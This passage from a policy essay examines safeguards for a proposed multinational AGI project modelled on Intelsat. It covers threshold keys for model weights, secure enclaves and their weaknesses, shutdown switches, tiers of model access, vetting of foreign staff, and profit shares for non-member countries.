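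Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. The simplest design in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), which uses related methods to let factories pool data, has this weakness because one trusted party generates and keeps the key. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for adapting AI models to private data, avoids the problem by having participants generate their shares of the key jointly, so no one ever has the whole key. A large enough group of participants can also unlock data for one chosen recipient without revealing it to anyone else.

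Washington would notice that under a plain six-of-nine rule, the United States would need five partners to unlock the model, but any six partners could do so without it. The project could prevent the partners from unlocking the model alone by encrypting the weights twice, once with an American key and once with a key that any five of the eight partners can reconstruct. This would match the voting rule, which requires agreement from both the United States and five partners.

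### What the host could still do

Divided keys protect a model in storage, but someone has to decrypt the weights before the model can run. A chip runs the model by multiplying the user's input by the weights, and weights scrambled by ordinary encryption would produce nonsense.

Some systems can run an AI model without revealing the weights to the user or the user's data to the provider, but they are slow. *SecureRouter* (2026), for example, splits each secret number into two random parts, so that 12 might become 5 and 7, and gives one part to each side. Each side can add up its own parts separately, but the two sides must exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers, which slows the computation.

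Even if a model with 100 layers needed only one exchange per layer, two sites 10,000 kilometres apart would take at least five seconds to produce each word. Real systems need several exchanges per layer, so they would be slower. The delay might be acceptable for a few very sensitive questions, but it would make a research program unworkable.

The more practical option, as in the Gulf, is to decrypt the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. The chip first sends the founders a signed statement of which software it is running. If they approve the software, six of them release the key to that chip alone. In principle, the host then supplies electricity and cooling but never sees the weights.

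*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes this sort of encrypted processing among the newer defences for weights, but a host with physical access to the servers can attack it. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that Intel processors use to certify which software is running. A host with those keys could claim to be running approved software while running something else. Chipmakers can make such attacks harder, but a safeguard against the American government has to withstand attacks with far more expensive equipment.

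Training is harder to protect than running a finished model, because the weights change at every step for months and engineers need to look at them when something goes wrong. The DeepMind paper notes that many people across a developer's teams get access to its weights. It recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they do. In MacAskill's project, most of the engineers with access would probably work for an American company, and half the chips would be in the United States. A few engineers could save a copy of the weights before anyone had divided the key.

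Six founders might also agree to unlock a model for an approved purpose and then be unable to lock it again, because the host could disconnect the building from the network and leave the model running.

Abecassis and colleagues accept that their advice against using foreign data centers might change if hardware security improves enough. For now, it seems sensible to assume that a determined host can eventually get the weights of any model it runs. Dividing the weights would still make getting them slower and more obvious, and might give the other members time to respond.

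### Shutdown switches

MacAskill proposes putting half of the data centers in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centers down, so the other countries could turn off the chips if the United States tried to take over the project after AGI was built.

The plan doesn't specify how many founders must agree to use a shutdown switch. If any one of the nine could use it, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so by mistake or in an unrelated quarrel in a given year, the chance of a needless shutdown that year would be about 17%. If six had to agree, the United States would need only three of its eight partners to side with it to block a shutdown.

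MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept these switches. His doubt seems justified, because few presidents would let New Zealand turn off a data center in Texas. He mentions a milder version by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and can destroy only those. If ownership followed the founders' investments, the eight partners would together own about 22% of the chips. Destroying them all would leave the United States with the other 78%, so this threat would be much weaker unless the partners negotiated a larger share.

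A switch that works by sending a signal also fails if the host blocks the signal. A better design would have the chips stop unless they received fresh permission every month, signed by enough of the founders. A host that cut the connection would then shut down its own chips. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* similarly proposes that states collectively hold off-switches over monitored computing power, with one state acting alone only in extreme cases.

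Monthly permission would change the earlier calculation of when a leader gains by excluding its partners. In that calculation, a leader with twelve months of stocks gained from exclusion in any contest shorter than 30 months. If the partners could impose the same losses after one month, the leader would gain only in a contest shorter than two and a half months. The best argument for building switches is that they would keep pace with AI development, while a halt to lithography sales would not.

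The switches would control only the project's own chips. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and if someone copied the weights to one of their data centers, the model could run there without anyone's permission. The switches therefore work only if the weights stay divided, which depends on protected chips that their host may be able to break into. Hastings-Woodhouse wants even a national AGI project to start work early on controls built into chips, partly so that countries can check one another's compliance with a future agreement. A coalition would need the same technology before signing a treaty that relied on it.

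The location of the data centers is a cruder safeguard, but it needs no new technology. If the partnership broke up, the eight partner countries would still physically control half of the project's chips. Each would have about 6% of the total on average, so the chips would be much more useful if the eight had already agreed to run them together.

### Who may use, test and change a model

Access to an AI model comes in several degrees, and a treaty that just promises "access" could mean any of them.

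| Level of access | What it allows | How the provider can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Asking questions and giving the model tasks | Close the account |
| Testing | Examining a model before release, sometimes with safeguards turned off | End the test, though the testers keep their findings |
| Customising | Training a special version on the provider's servers | Delete the version or block its use |
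| Copy of the weights | Running and changing the model without permission | It can't, unless the chips enforce limits |

Members of Intelsat for AGI would get surprisingly little access to its models. They could buy frontier chips, and they would share profits and votes. But the only model access the draft treaty gives them is the right to pay to use models that the project has opened to others. Non-members in good standing would get the same right. The founders would have no guaranteed right to the newest model or the methods behind it. The original Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data. Forethought's study of it suggests a similar arrangement for AI, with full technological access for founders and less for everyone else, but MacAskill's draft doesn't include one.

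Governments have more experience with testing than with any other level of access. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, starting with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 the companies also let both institutes probe their safeguards, and fixed flaws that the testers found. So American companies have let a foreign government examine unreleased models closely without giving it the weights.

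Companies grant this access voluntarily, the institutes can't stop a release, and most countries have no comparable arrangement. An order as broad as the one in June 2026, which applied to every foreign national, would also cover British testers. A coalition could turn the practice into a right by letting every founder's testers examine a model as soon as training ended. The leading country would give up little secrecy, and it would find a delay much harder to hide because its partners would at least know that a better model existed. In the Norland example, they might not know this.

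Members would also need to know how the project used its chips. A laboratory can start using a new model for research before calling it finished, but doing so takes a lot of computing power. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists reports on data center use as one possible next step for national regulators. If a joint project sent such reports to all its members, they would have reason to ask about any large, unexplained block of computing time.

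Warnings about dangerous abilities should also reach all member governments at once. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that sends each message to all its recipients simultaneously, so no office can hold it back from the next. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. A coalition would want the same arrangement, because otherwise the host government would learn of a breakthrough before the other members.

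### Foreign staff and security clearance

A partner's own researchers inside the laboratory could be a better safeguard than any report. They would notice if colleagues were using an undisclosed model, and they would learn how to train the next one. This safeguard depends on who decides which of the partner's researchers may enter.

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are outside the Five Eyes arrangements for sharing secrets. American export rules on military technology could also stop their citizens from seeing technical work, even if every government in the project wanted them to take part. If the host alone grants clearances, it can keep a partner's researchers away from the most important work and cite security as the reason, and the partner would have no way to check whether that was true.

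Governments could instead accept one another's vetting. That was roughly what happened at Los Alamos, where the Americans relied on British assurances about Klaus Fuchs. A joint vetting office, with staff from several members and a right of appeal, would partly avoid both problems. It would be slow to set up, and American security agencies would probably resist it.

MAGIC would use strict background checks and continued monitoring of its researchers' lives. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to nuclear facilities, where monitors look at employees' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. MAGIC would choose researchers based on their expertise, conflicts of interest and security risk, and would seek international balance where possible. This gives small countries little assurance, because strict security checks will tend to favour citizens of the host country and its closest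 allies.

MAGIC's researchers would also sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left. This would protect secrets, but a country that sent its best people might never benefit from what they learned. Since each researcher would see only part of the work, even a country with a dozen researchers in the laboratory might not be able to train a model if the project ended.

CERN takes nearly the opposite approach. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. That independence would be valuable in an AI project, where an engineer might have to report that the host was breaking the rules. But CERN's convention also lets each member withhold information to protect its own security. Members rarely have much reason to use that exception in particle physics, but it could cover almost everything worth sharing in frontier AI.

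### What countries outside would get

Countries that stay out of Intelsat for AGI but remain in good standing would share 10% of the equity. They would split half of that equally and the other half by population.

Suppose 150 countries with 6 billion people qualify, and the project earns $1 trillion a year in profit. Each country would get about $333 million, plus $8.33 per person. A country of 1 million would receive about $342 per person, but one of 200 million would receive only about $10. The average per person across all the countries would be under $17. Even if profits reached $20 trillion, that average would be about $333, which would be a poor substitute for wages if AGI had replaced most human work.

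Members would promise to respect non-member countries' sovereignty and give them a fair share of the resources that AI makes newly valuable. Non-members apparently couldn't buy frontier chips, because that right is reserved for members. They could then use the project's models only through an account, and would have no good alternative if the project closed it.

Belfield proposes instead that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Only certified countries could import advanced chips. A country could qualify through its own laws, without buying a share in anything, but the scheme would depend on chip exporters honouring the agency's decisions.

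MacAskill's version gives the shareholders more discretion. Judging whether a country is in good standing and enforcing the project's promises are both major decisions. If the United States could pass such decisions alone, it could take away a country's income and access in a single vote. Also requiring six founders to agree would prevent that, but the United States could still veto any attempt to enforce the promises, including against itself.
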